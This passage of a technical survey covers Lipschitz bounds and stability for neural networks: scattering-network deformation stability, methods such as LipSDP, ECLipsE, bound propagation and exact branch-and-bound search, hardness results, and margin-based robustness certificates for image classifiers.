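Mallat's network convolves, so it treats every position the same way. *Random Dyadic Shift Scattering* (Chung, 2026) studies a one-dimensional network that instead divides the line into intervals of length 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, computes a wavelet coefficient on each interval, and uses the coefficient to build an output from smaller wavelets. A small warp can move a detail across the boundary between two intervals and change the coefficients sharply. For a single grid of Haar wavelets with a fixed number of scales, the difference between warping before the network and warping after it grows like the square root of the slope. Averaging over randomly shifted grids makes this difference proportional to the slope.

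Averaging also prevents the error from building up across scales. For smooth wavelets and twice differentiable deformations, Chung proves a stability bound whose constant does not depend on the number of scales. With a single grid and a uniform stretch, the worst-case error grows at least like the square root of the number of scales whenever a certain constant is positive. Chung computed this constant for two wavelets and stretches of 5%, 10% and 20%. It was positive each time, but there is no proof that it always is. Wavelets with proportional bandwidths therefore do not guarantee this kind of stability if the network ties them to one grid.

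### Bounded signals and additive perturbations

A deformation moves a signal's values without changing them, so it leaves the sup norm unchanged. Balan and colleagues point out that their theorem for the squared modulus, which requires both inputs to have sup norm at most $R$, therefore applies to a signal and its warped copy whenever the signal meets that bound. The decoupling argument then works as before. On a pixel grid, warping also involves interpolation. Linear interpolation keeps pixel values in range because it averages them, but cubic interpolation can overshoot near an edge, so the warped image may need clipping.

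Limits on energy are less convenient, because stretching a signal increases its energy. In two dimensions, a deformation with slope at most 1/2 can double the L2 norm. A theorem for signals with L2 norm at most $E$ then has to allow for warped signals with norm up to $2E$.

Stability to warping and stability to additive perturbations are different guarantees. The one-pixel shift of the striped image adds a perturbation of L2 norm 224, so a guarantee for perturbations of norm up to 1 does not cover it. Every warp leaves a uniformly gray image unchanged, so a deformation bound does not limit the effect of noise added to that image.

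An extractor can be nonexpansive without being stable under warping, and vice versa. The Fourier magnitudes are nonexpansive but unstable under stretching. No warp affects the largest value of a continuous image, but adding a bright spot can raise that value by a large amount, however small the spot's L2 norm.

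## Computing the constant over a bounded region

The bounds in the earlier sections use only a few numbers per layer, such as a spectral norm or the Bessel bounds in the linear program. Software with access to a trained network's weights can instead use the full weight matrices and the region that contains the inputs. The resulting bounds are often much smaller but take more computation.

### The gap in AlexNet and GoogLeNet

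In a 2018 study, Zou and colleagues estimated AlexNet's Lipschitz constant in three ways and applied two of these methods to GoogLeNet, a deeper image classifier from 2014. Both networks had learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, and the features came from the last convolutional layer.

| Estimate | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | Relation to the true constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the layers' constants | 2,510 | $9.67\times10^{12}$ | upper bound |
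| Largest local constant at 500 images | 1.44 | not reported | lower bound |
| Largest ratio over a million pairs of images | 0.0073 | 0.048 | lower bound |

AlexNet has five convolutional layers, with constants between 0.26 and 16.1. Zou and colleagues count 21 layers in GoogLeNet, with constants between 2.2 and 7.6. Their geometric mean is about 4.2, but the 21 constants multiply to nearly ten trillion. The estimates place the true constant over all images between 1.44 and 2,510 for AlexNet, and between 0.048 and $9.67\times10^{12}$ for GoogLeNet, though only the upper bounds can support a guarantee.

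Zou and colleagues give two reasons why the product is so large. First, the layers are misaligned, as described earlier. Multiplying their matrices before taking the norm would remove this effect. Second, ReLU and max pooling discard part of the difference between two signals. To measure ReLU's contribution, they replaced it with the identity and compared random pairs of images again. The largest ratio rose from 0.0073 to 0.091 in AlexNet, a factor of 12, and from 0.048 to 1,100 in GoogLeNet, a factor of about 23,000.

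Pairs of photographs give very low estimates partly because the steepest direction changes from one image to the next. The change in the features is an average over all the linear pieces on the segment between the two images, and no single direction is steep along the whole segment. The difference between two photographs is also unlikely to point in a steep direction. An AlexNet input has 227 × 227 × 3 = 154,587 values, so a linear map that stretched one direction by 1.44 and sent all the others to zero would typically stretch a random direction by only $1.44/\sqrt{154{,}587}$, or about 0.004. Differences between photographs are not random directions, so this figure only gives a sense of the scale.

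Zou and colleagues also moved an image along its steepest direction and found that the ratio came close to the local constant only for very small steps. For 50 images, they kept moving along this direction until AlexNet changed its label, which took a change of about 1% of the image's norm. Even at that distance, the steepest direction was more effective than most of the 1,000 random directions they tried for each image.

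They considered 1.44 nearly tight because 50 photographs of one kind of fish, the tench, had local constants in the same range as all 500 images. However, Jordan and Dimakis computed the exact constants of small networks and found that sampling missed steeper pieces. The largest gradient in a random sample was 42% too low in one experiment and 33% too low in another.

### A network with two ReLUs

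A small example shows how a bounded region helps. Let

$$f(x)=3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-1).$$

The first unit is on when $x>0$ and contributes 3 to the slope. The second is on when $x<-1$ and contributes $(-2)\cdot(-1)=2$. The slope of $f$ is therefore 2 below −1, 0 between −1 and 0, and 3 above 0, so the global Lipschitz constant is 3. The product of the two weight matrices' spectral norms, $\sqrt2$ and $\sqrt{13}$, is about 5.1.

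For a better bound, write the slope as $3s_1+2s_2$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are 1 for a unit that is on and 0 for one that is off. Then check which values each can take in the region:

| Interval | First unit | Second unit | Bound on the slope | True constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 to 3 | can switch | can switch | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 |
| −1.5 to −0.5 | always off | can switch | 0 + 2 = 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | always on | always off | 3 + 0 = 3 | 3 |

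On the large interval, the bound is too high because it allows both units to be on at once, which never happens. On the interval from −1.5 to −0.5, the first unit cannot switch on, so this error disappears. The true constant is also smaller there because the steepest piece lies outside the interval.

A ReLU that cannot switch within the region is linear there, because it either always outputs 0 or always passes its input on unchanged. If no unit can switch, the whole network is linear on the region, and its exact Lipschitz constant is the norm of a single matrix.

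Splitting the large interval at 0 also gives the exact constant. The first unit is off below 0, where the bound is 2, and the second unit is off above 0, where the bound is 3. The true constant is the larger of these bounds, 3.

### Semidefinite programs

In 2019, Mahyar Fazlyab and colleagues introduced LipSDP, which computes an upper bound on a network's global L2 constant from the network's weights. For each ReLU, it uses only the fact that if the input changes by $u$, the output changes by some $v$ between 0 and $u$, so $v(u-v)\ge0$. The same inequality holds for any activation whose slope stays between 0 and 1, including tanh and the sigmoid. LipSDP multiplies each of these inequalities by a nonnegative coefficient, adds them up, and searches for the coefficients that give the smallest bound.

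Take $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, for which the product of the spectral norms is 2. If $x$ changes by $t$ and the outputs of the two units change by $v$ and $w$, then $v(t-v)\ge0$ and $w(-t-w)\ge0$. Expanding both sides confirms that

$$t^2-(v+w)^2=2\,v(t-v)+2\,w(-t-w)+(t-v+w)^2.$$

No term on the right can be negative, so $|v+w|\le|t|$. This proves that the Lipschitz constant is at most 1, which is exact.

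For a general network with one hidden layer and matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, LipSDP finds the smallest $\gamma$ for which some diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ with nonnegative entries satisfies

$$\begin{pmatrix} I & -W_1^\top\Lambda & 0\\ -\Lambda W_1 & 2\Lambda & -W_2^\top\\ 0 & -W_2 & \gamma I\end{pmatrix}\succeq0.$$

The symbol $\succeq0$ means the matrix is positive semidefinite, so its quadratic form is never negative. The entries of $\Lambda$ are the weights on the units' inequalities, and $\sqrt\gamma$ is the Lipschitz bound. In the example, $\Lambda$ is the identity and $\gamma=1$. Each further layer adds a block to the matrix. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, call LipSDP the least conservative method that runs in polynomial time, but note that it scales badly to deep and wide networks.

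The network's offsets do not appear in this matrix, so LipSDP's bound cannot account for two units never being on together. For the two-unit network $f$ above, LipSDP gives 5, only slightly below the product's 5.1.

#### Working layer by layer

Later methods replace the large problem with a sequence of small ones. ECLipsE-Fast, from 2024, doesn't need a semidefinite solver. Starting from $M_1=I$, it computes for each layer $k$

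$$\Lambda_k=\frac{1}{\sigma_{\max}(W_kM_k^{-1}W_k^\top)}\,I,\qquad M_{k+1}=2\Lambda_k-\Lambda_kW_kM_k^{-1}W_k^\top\Lambda_k,$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value. If $W$ is the network's last matrix and $M$ is the last $M_k$, the Lipschitz bound is $\sqrt{\sigma_{\max}(WM^{-1}W^\top)}$.

The matrix $M_k$ describes an ellipsoid, $h^\top M_kh\le1$, that contains every change $h$ in the signals entering layer $k$ when the input changes by a distance of at most 1. The product rule bounds only the length of $h$, so it doesn't account for which directions the earlier layers can produce.

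For $|x|$, ECLipsE-Fast gives a bound of $\sqrt2$, between the product's 2 and LipSDP's 1. Syed and Hu point out that ECLipsE-Fast chooses $\Lambda_k$ without using the next layer's weights, so the choice is not optimal in general. They allow $\Lambda_k$ to be multiplied by any number $c_k$ between 0 and 2. For $|x|$ the bound becomes $\sqrt{2/c_1}$, which approaches the exact value as $c_1$ approaches 2. They also derive other formulas for $\Lambda_k$, some of which replace the singular value with sums of absolute values. Every formula gives a valid bound, so one can try several and keep the smallest bound.

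*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) reviews two slower alternatives. The full ECLipsE method solves a small semidefinite program for each layer, and its bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's. EP-LipSDP rewrites LipSDP's large semidefinite program as an eigenvalue problem with the same optimal bound.

#### Using the region

Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, extended the layer-by-layer method to inputs in a ball of radius $\delta$. In each layer, their algorithm takes four steps:

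1. It computes every unit's input at the center of the ball.
2. It bounds how fast that input can change. For a unit with weight row $w$, the bound is $\sqrt{wM_k^{-1}w^\top}$, the largest value that $w\cdot h$ can reach in the ellipsoid.
3. It multiplies this bound by $\delta$ to find how far the unit's input can move from its value at the center.
4. It finds the smallest and largest slopes of the activation in that range, and uses them in place of 0 and 1 when it computes the next ellipsoid.

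For example, if a ReLU's input is 0.8 at the center of a ball and changes at a rate of at most 5, the input stays positive throughout the ball when the radius is less than 0.16. The ReLU's smallest and largest slopes are then both 1, so the algorithm treats it as linear.

Xu and Sivaranjani proved that narrower slope ranges never make the optimal semidefinite bound worse. In their experiments, the local bounds approached the norm of the Jacobian at the ball's center as the ball shrank. Their algorithms also ran several orders of magnitude faster than traditional semidefinite methods, and their running time grows linearly with network depth. The smaller random networks in these tests had 5 to 25 layers of 10 to 60 units.

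The paper's formula for tanh takes the largest slope from whichever end of the range is nearer to zero, which is wrong if the range contains zero. For the range from −1 to 2, it gives 0.42, but the largest slope is 1, at zero. This error could make the final bound too low. The paper's general definition, the largest slope anywhere in the range, is correct.

Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, used a semidefinite program to bound the constant around one target input, and added a test that can confirm the bound is exact. Because these programs become intractable with hundreds of ReLUs, they constructed a smaller network that behaves identically near the target. Such reductions are possible because ReLU networks are locally linear, so one can delete units that stay off near the target and merge units that stay on into the next layer's matrix.

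### Bounds on the Jacobian

Another approach is to bound every entry of the Jacobian over the region. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) does this for the box of inputs within a sup-norm distance $\varepsilon$ of a given image.

The method first works forward through the network, computing a lower and an upper limit on each unit's input. In the first layer, the input to a unit with weights $w$ can move by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ from its value at the center of the region. A unit whose two limits have the same sign cannot switch between active and inactive within the region.

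The method then builds the Jacobian backward from the output. If $J_{i+1}$ contains the derivatives with respect to the outputs of layer $i$, the derivatives with respect to that layer's inputs are

$$J_i=J_{i+1}\,\Delta_i\,W_i,$$

where the diagonal matrix $\Delta_i$ contains the slopes of the ReLUs. A unit that cannot switch has a known slope and adds no error. If a unit can switch, its slope can be anything from 0 to 1 for the purposes of the bound, and the method has to limit the product of that slope and an entry of $J_{i+1}$.

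Suppose that entry, $j$, lies between −1.5 and 1.5. Interval arithmetic, which keeps only a lower and an upper limit, gives the same limits for the product, a gap of 3. Shi and colleagues instead bound the product between two sloping lines, $0.5j-0.75$ and $0.5j+0.75$, so the gap is only 1.5. They prove that no other straight lines give tighter limits. The lines also preserve the product's dependence on $j$, which allows errors to cancel in later steps.

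Finally, the method bounds the sum of absolute values along each row of the Jacobian. The largest of these bounds is an upper bound on the sup-norm constant. RecurJac, an earlier method, uses interval limits for this step. The results below are averages over 100 test images.

| Data and network | Layer product | RecurJac | Shi and colleagues | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 3 layers, fully connected | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 | 5 s |
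| MNIST digits, 4 layers, convolutional | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 | 8 s |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 6 layers, convolutional | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million | 30 s |
| TinyImageNet photographs, 6 layers, convolutional | 87 million | 714,000 | 25,100 | 137 s |

On TinyImageNet, the new bound is about 3,500 times smaller than the product, but it is still large. It allows a change of 0.001 in every pixel value to move an output by 25.

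Splitting can tighten these bounds, as it did in the two-unit example. The program picks a unit that can switch and treats its on and off states as separate cases. A minute of splitting reduced the bound for the fully connected MNIST network from 688 to 397, but only from 5,473 to 5,459 for the convolutional one.

### Exact search

Jordan and Dimakis computed the exact constant of small ReLU networks with a method called LipMIP, which handles the L1 and sup norms. It writes the calculation of the network and its Jacobian as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be 0 or 1. Each ReLU has a variable $a$ that is 1 when the unit is on. Multiplying a number $y$ by $a$ is not linear, but if $y$ lies between $L$ and $U$, the product $z=ay$ is the only number that satisfies

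$$La\le z\le Ua,\qquad y-U(1-a)\le z\le y-L(1-a).$$

For $a=0$ the first pair of inequalities gives $z=0$, and for $a=1$ the second pair gives $z=y$. The encoding needs finite limits $L$ and $U$, so it works only on a bounded input domain. On a smaller domain, the limits are tighter and fewer units can switch between active and inactive.

A branch-and-bound search extends the splitting of the two-unit example to larger networks. *LipBaB* (2021) introduced such a search for ReLU networks and any p-norm, and *ExLipBaB* extends it to all piecewise linear networks. The search keeps a list of input regions, each with an upper bound on its slope, and repeats these steps:

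1. Take the region with the largest upper bound and find the first unit that can switch in it.
2. Divide the region according to that unit's state, and compute a new upper bound for each part.
3. If no unit can switch in a part, compute its exact slope, which is a lower bound for the whole network.
4. Discard every region whose upper bound is below the best lower bound so far.

When no regions remain, the best lower bound is the exact constant. A user can also stop early and keep the largest remaining upper bound, which is valid but may be loose. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, LipMIP's upper bound for the fully connected MNIST network after two minutes was 14,219, over four times the layer product.

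### Tightness and running time

Exact values show how loose other bounds are. Jordan and Dimakis measured the errors of several methods in the sup norm. One experiment used networks with 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 20 units, over boxes of size 0.1 around handwritten digits. The other used networks with 10 inputs and hidden layers of 20, 30 and 20 units, over the unit cube.

| Method | Excess on small boxes | Excess on the unit cube |
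|---|---|---|
| LipMIP with fractional values of $a$ allowed | 39% | 362% |
| FastLip, an early version of RecurJac | 63% | 388% |
| LipSDP | 114% | 39% |
| Layer product | 213% | 997% |

The first two methods use the region and did better on the small boxes, where fewer units can switch. On the whole cube, LipSDP was far more accurate than either, even though it ignores the region. The two experiments used different networks and data, so the size of the region may not explain the whole difference. Exact search took 69 seconds on average for the digits and 39 seconds for the cube, while FastLip took about a thousandth of a second.

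The 2026 tests in *ExLipBaB* compare global L2 constants for networks that predict the age of abalone, the quality of wine or the demand for rental bicycles. The MaxMin activation sorts its inputs in pairs.

| Task | Layer sizes | Activation | Layer product | LipSDP | Exact | Time for exact search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 9, 16, 16, 1 | ReLU | 14.27 | 11.22 | 11.21 | 21 s |
| Abalone | 9, 16, 16, 1 | MaxMin | 10.41 | 8.83 | 4.49 | 6 min |
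| Wine | 11, 12, 12, 1 | ReLU | 5.86 | 1.84 | 1.74 | 37 s |
| Wine | 11, 12, 12, 1 | MaxMin | 3.78 | 2.87 | 2.79 | 2 s |
| Wine | 11, 24, 24, 1 | MaxMin | 6.10 | 4.70 | 4.23 | 6 min |
| Bicycles | 13, 20, 16, 8, 3 | ReLU | 30,848 | no valid bound | 10,802 | 11 h |

LipSDP took about half a minute for the ReLU networks of the first and third rows, and a newer version for MaxMin took about a hundredth of a second. The bounds were usually within about 10% of the exact constant, but for the abalone network with MaxMin the bound was nearly twice the exact constant. The running time of the exact search is far less predictable. When MaxMin replaced ReLU in the bicycle network, the search was still unfinished after 24 hours.

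One variant of LipSDP, which also couples pairs of units, returned some values that are too low to be upper bounds. It gave 1.30 for the small wine network with ReLU, whose exact constant is 1.74, and 5,895 for the bicycle network, whose exact constant is 10,802. The 11.22 in the table comes from the same variant, so it is not a guaranteed upper bound, although it is above the exact value. The 1.84 comes from the standard variant, which has one weight per unit.

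Restricting the inputs makes the exact search faster as well as the constant smaller. For the larger wine network with MaxMin:

| Range of each input | Exact constant | Time |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 to 0.1 | 3.32 | 5 s |
| −0.2 to 0.2 | 3.61 | 40 s |
| −0.4 to 0.4 | 4.12 | 136 s |
| −1 to 1 | 4.23 | 365 s |
| all real numbers | 4.23 | 377 s |

For this network, shrinking the range from ±1 to ±0.1 made the search about 70 times faster but reduced the constant by only 22%.

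### Why exact computation is hard

Scaman and Virmaux's NP-hardness result concerned the L2 constant. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, extended it to every p-norm. The direct way to compute the constant is to list all the network's linear pieces. Their number can grow like $n^{(\ell-1)d}$ for a network with $d$ inputs, $\ell$ layers (counting the output layer) and at most $n$ units per hidden layer. Froese, Grillo and colleagues also show that this method is essentially optimal in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that certain logic problems require exponential time.

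The constant is also hard to approximate. Under the same hypothesis, Jordan and Dimakis proved that no polynomial-time algorithm for the L1 or sup norm can guarantee an estimate within a factor of $N^{1-c}$ of the true constant, where $N$ is the size of the network's description and $c$ is any positive number. For large networks, this rules out even very crude polynomial-time guarantees.

Bounding the inputs does not remove the difficulty. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, studied the simple networks

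$$f(x)=\sum_{r=1}^{n}\mathrm{ReLU}(a_r\cdot x).$$

Deciding whether the L2 constant reaches a given threshold is NP-complete, both on the whole space and on the unit ball. The gradient of $f$ is the sum of the vectors $a_r$ whose units are on, so the constant is the length of the longest sum of any subset of the vectors $a_r$, and there are $2^n$ subsets. Limiting the inputs to the unit ball doesn't change the constant, because the network has no offsets. Every unit's switching boundary passes through the origin, so every linear piece extends into every ball around the origin, however small.

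Computing the constant over a bounded region can be hard even for a network with a single input. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) shows that, for deep ReLU networks that map the interval from 0 to 1 to a single number, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor smaller than 22/21, or about 5%, unless P = NP. The proof uses a tent function, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying it $n$ times produces $2^n$ linear pieces, but the number of layers grows only in proportion to $n$, and each layer has a fixed number of units. A bounded region therefore makes the exact constant easy to compute only if few units can switch within it.

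## From a stable feature extractor to a certified prediction

A classifier gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest score. A perturbation can change the prediction only by closing the gap between the winning score and another one. A Lipschitz constant limits how fast that gap can close, so dividing the gap by the limit gives a distance within which the prediction cannot change.

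### The margin certificate

Let $F(x)$ be the vector of scores for an input $x$, and let $c$ be the class with the highest score. The margin is the winning score minus the runner-up's:

$$m(x)=F_c(x)-\max_{j\ne c}F_j(x).$$

Suppose that $F$ has L2 Lipschitz constant at most $L$, and that a perturbation $\delta$ changes the scores by $a=F(x+\delta)-F(x)$. If class $j$ catches up with class $c$, then $a_j-a_c$ is at least as large as the original gap between them. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

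$$m(x)\le F_c(x)-F_j(x)\le a_j-a_c\le\sqrt2\,\sqrt{a_c^2+a_j^2}\le\sqrt2\,\|a\|\le\sqrt2\,L\,\|\delta\|.$$

The prediction therefore stays the same whenever

$$\|\delta\|<\frac{m(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved the certificate in this form in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. The $\sqrt2$ appears because two scores can change at once. The smallest change that closes a margin of 2 lowers the top score by 1 and raises the runner-up by 1, which moves the score vector by $\sqrt2$. Lowering the top score alone would move it by 2. With $L=1$, the certified radius is therefore $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. If a proof bounds the squared Lipschitz constant by $B$, the radius is $m(x)/\sqrt{2B}$.

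These are the scores before any final softmax. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so it doesn't affect the prediction, and Tsuzuku and colleagues leave it out of the calculation.

Luo and colleagues and Brau and colleagues state the certificate for any p-norm. If $L$ measures both input and output distances in the p-norm, the certified radius is

$$\frac{m(x)}{2^{1/q}\,L},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

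The factor $2^{1/q}$ is 1 for $p=1$, $\sqrt2$ for $p=2$ and 2 for the sup norm. In the sup norm, the highest score can fall by $L\|\delta\|_\infty$ while the second-highest rises by the same amount. For $p=1$, the changes in the two scores add up to at most $L\|\delta\|_1$.

An L2 radius $r$ also gives a sup-norm radius of $r/\sqrt d$ for an input with $d$ values, but this is usually small. A 32 × 32 color image has 3,072 values, so an L2 radius of 0.5 guarantees the prediction only against changes of up to 0.009 in each value, or about 2.3 gray levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

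A better bound uses a separate constant for each pair of classes. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, call the constant $L_{cj}$ of the difference $F_c-F_j$ a cross-Lipschitz constant. The certified radius is then

$$\min_{j\ne c}\frac{F_c(x)-F_j(x)}{L_{cj}}.$$

This radius is never smaller than the earlier one, because $L_{cj}\le\sqrt2\,L$, and it can be much larger. For example, if two classes have scores $10x$ and $9x$, the margin at $x=2$ is 2. The score vector has constant $\sqrt{181}\approx13.5$, so the first formula gives a radius of 0.105. But the difference between the scores is $x$, which has constant 1, so the second formula gives 2, the exact distance to the boundary at $x=0$. The two scores rise together, which increases $L$ but does not affect which class scores higher.

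### Certified robust accuracy

A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. For example, a classifier that labels every image "cat" has an infinite certified radius at every input. As Brau and colleagues point out, if a model is confidently wrong about an image, the certificate guarantees only that it gives every nearby image the same wrong label.

Researchers therefore report certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated $\varepsilon$. If a model labels 80 of 100 test images correctly, and 50 of those 80 have a certified radius of at least 0.5, its certified robust accuracy at $\varepsilon=0.5$ is 50%. The 20 misclassified images count as failures whatever their radii. On a test set with ten equally common classes, the classifier that always predicts "cat" scores 10% at every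 $\varepsilon$.

The true robust accuracy is the share of inputs with a correct prediction that no perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ can change, whether or not anyone can prove it. Certified robust accuracy is a lower bound on this number, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. If an attack of size 0.5 changes 15 of the 80 correct predictions above, the true robust accuracy lies between 50% and 65%.

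Robustness and certifiability are also separate properties. Brau and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier, where an input's distance to the decision boundary has an exact formula but may be tiny. Conversely, training on heavily augmented data may produce a model that is hard to fool but whose robustness cannot be proved.

### Certificates on a bounded input domain

The proof of the certificate uses only two inputs, $x$ and $x+\delta$, so if every allowed input lies in a set $S$, a Lipschitz constant that is valid on $S$ is enough. If $S$ is convex, the largest slope on $S$ is such a constant, by the Jacobian rule. For images with pixel values from 0 to 1, the certificate then covers every perturbed image that is also in this range. Clipping the input to this range first extends the guarantee to perturbations that leave it, because clipping is nonexpansive.

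If the constant is valid only on a ball of radius $R$ around $x$, the certified radius cannot exceed $R$, since the constant gives no information about inputs outside the ball. Hein and Andriushchenko proved that any $R$ gives a valid certificate, so one can choose the best:

$$\max_{R>0}\;\min\left\{R,\;\min_{j\ne c}\frac{F_c(x)-F_j(x)}{L_{cj}(x,R)}\right\},$$

where $L_{cj}(x,R)$ is the largest slope of $F_c-F_j$ on the ball. A larger ball raises the cap $R$ but may include steeper points, which lowers the second term. The best choice is usually the radius at which the two are equal, and Hein and Andriushchenko find it by binary search. Their theorem assumes a differentiable classifier. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) extends it to Lipschitz functions in general, which includes ReLU networks.

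#### A worked example

Suppose the difference between two scores is $g(x)=x^2-1$ and the input is $x=2$. At this input, the difference is 3, and the nearest point where the prediction changes is $x=1$, so the true distance is 1. The absolute slope of $g$ is $2|x|$. Since $g$ is already a difference of scores, no factor of $\sqrt2$ is needed.

| Where the constant holds | Constant | 3 ÷ constant | Certified radius |
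|---|---|---|---|
| All real numbers | none | | none |
| −10 to 10 | 20 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| −3 to 3 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Within 0.3 of $x=2$ | 4.6 | 0.65 | 0.3 |
| Within 0.58 of $x=2$ | 5.16 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Within 1 of $x=2$ | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On a ball of radius $R$, the largest slope is $2(2+R)$. The best radius solves $R=3/(4+2R)$, which gives $R=\sqrt{10}/2-1\approx0.58$.

This is still well below 1 because the steepest point of the ball lies on the far side of $x$ from the boundary. Three changes recover some of the loss:

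- Comparing every point only with $x=2$, as Zou and colleagues do in their definition of a local constant, gives a ratio of at most $4+R$. The certified radius rises to $\sqrt7-2$, or about 0.65.
- If no allowed input lies outside the interval from −2 to 2, the constant is 4 and the radius is 0.75. For images, Hein and Andriushchenko likewise suggest taking the largest slope only over the part of the ball where pixel values stay between 0 and 1.
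- Replacing the score difference with $|x|-1$ leaves every prediction unchanged. The constant is now 1 for all inputs, the margin at $x=2$ is 1, and the certified radius is exactly 1.

The last of these changes works because $|x|-1$ is the signed distance to the boundary. Brau and colleagues note that the distance to any decision boundary has slope 1 almost everywhere, and that some researchers design classifiers to output this distance. A weak certificate can therefore result from how the scores vary rather than from the boundary itself.

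#### How much the local constant helps

Hein and Andriushchenko compared local and global certificates on networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. They trained the networks on handwritten digits (MNIST) or small photographs (CIFAR-10), with either no regularization or one of three kinds. On average, the certified radius from the global constant was between 13% and 69% of the radius from the local one.

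However, their global constant was a product of norms, which overestimates the true global constant. Tsuzuku and colleagues separated the two effects on a small network for 28 × 28 images. They estimated by what factor each step shrinks the certificate, compared with the smallest perturbation that an attack could find:

| Step | Ordinary training | Training for large margins |
|---|---|---|
| Using an upper bound instead of the global constant | 39.9 | 1.42 |
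| Using the global instead of the local constant | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| Using the local constant instead of the attack's distance | 1.82 | 1.15 |

With ordinary training, nearly all of the loss came from the loose upper bound. The split between the rows is approximate, because Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated the true constants from the largest gradients they found, but the overall gap doesn't depend on these estimates. The median certified radius was 0.012, and the attack's median perturbation was 0.97, about 80 times as large.

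A radius of 0.012 allows a change of one gray level in nine pixels. The network trained for large margins, using a method described in the next section, had a median certified radius of 1.02. Because pixel values are bounded between 0 and 1, changing a single pixel of a grayscale image moves the image by at most 1 in L2 norm. A radius above 1 therefore rules out every single-pixel attack, and Tsuzuku and colleagues could guarantee this for more than half of the test images.

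### The classifier's share of the constant

The scattering and convolutional proofs bound the constant of a feature extractor $\Phi$, but the certificate needs the constant of the scores. In the simplest case, the classifier is linear and gives class $i$ the score $w_i\cdot\Phi(x)+b_i$. The difference between the scores of classes $c$ and $j$ depends on the features only through $w_c-w_j$, so by the composition rule its constant is at most $\|w_c-w_j\|\,L_\Phi$, where $L_\Phi$ is the extractor's constant. Tsuzuku and colleagues use this for a second form of their certificate:

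$$\min_{j\ne c}\frac{F_c(x)-F_j(x)}{\|w_c-w_j\|\,L_\Phi}.$$

If the extractor is nonexpansive, the margin is 2 and the weight difference has norm 20, the certified radius is $2/20=0.1$. A perturbation of this size, spread evenly over a 32 × 32 color image, changes each value by less than half a gray level. If the extractor is instead the Haar network with squares, whose Lipschitz constant on signals between −1 and 1 is at most 8, the certified radius falls to 0.0125.

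The radius calculation has to include every class, because the runner-up does not always determine the result. If the runner-up trails by 2 with a weight difference of norm 4, it allows a radius of 0.5. A third class that trails by 3 with a weight difference of norm 20 allows only 0.15.

In feature space, the boundary between classes $c$ and $j$ is flat, so the distance from $\Phi(x)$ to it is exactly the score gap divided by $\|w_c-w_j\|$. If the extractor is nonexpansive, the input must move at least this far for the features to reach the boundary.

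Shrinking the features by a constant factor therefore doesn't enlarge the certified radius if the classifier's weights grow by the same factor. The radius depends on how far apart the extractor keeps images of different classes. If the features of a cat and a dog are 0.2 apart, the line between them crosses the decision boundary, so the two certified radii add up to at most 0.2, even if the images are 20 apart.

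Normalization steps between the features and the classifier also contribute to the overall Lipschitz constant. After training, batch normalization, which rescales each channel using statistics from the training data, is a fixed linear map. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest value of $|\gamma_i|/\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\varepsilon}$, where $\gamma_i$ is the channel's learned gain, $\sigma_i^2$ is its stored variance and $\varepsilon$ is here a small constant. A channel with gain 1 and standard deviation 0.01 multiplies differences by about 100. Tsuzuku and colleagues observed that such layers can cancel the effect of limiting the weight matrices.

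### Scattering features under attack

A scattering network is nonexpansive, but attacks on classifiers built on it show that this can do little to make the final prediction robust. In *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning*, Oyallon, Zagoruyko and colleagues (2018) trained a linear classifier on scattering features of ImageNet photographs. It chose the correct class out of 1,000 17.4% of the time. They then attacked the classifier by changing every pixel value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient, and looked for the smallest amount that produced a chosen wrong label.

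In their example, a perturbation of 0.15 changed the predicted class from tiger cat to magnetic compass. They concluded that a 1-Lipschitz feature extractor is not sufficient for visual robustness when the classifier is linear, and suggested that a nonlinear classifier designed for robustness might do better. They report no accuracy under attack, so the experiment illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is.

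The choice of norm explains part of the result. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.15 in each of the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 color image has an L2 norm of about 58. The features of a nonexpansive extractor can then also move by up to 58.

In *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, Su and Kempe (2023) replaced the first layer of a small convolutional network with a scattering network and measured accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. In some versions, they also added Gaussian noise to the scattering features. The "monkeys" in the title refers to an earlier network whose first layer imitates the visual cortex of macaques.

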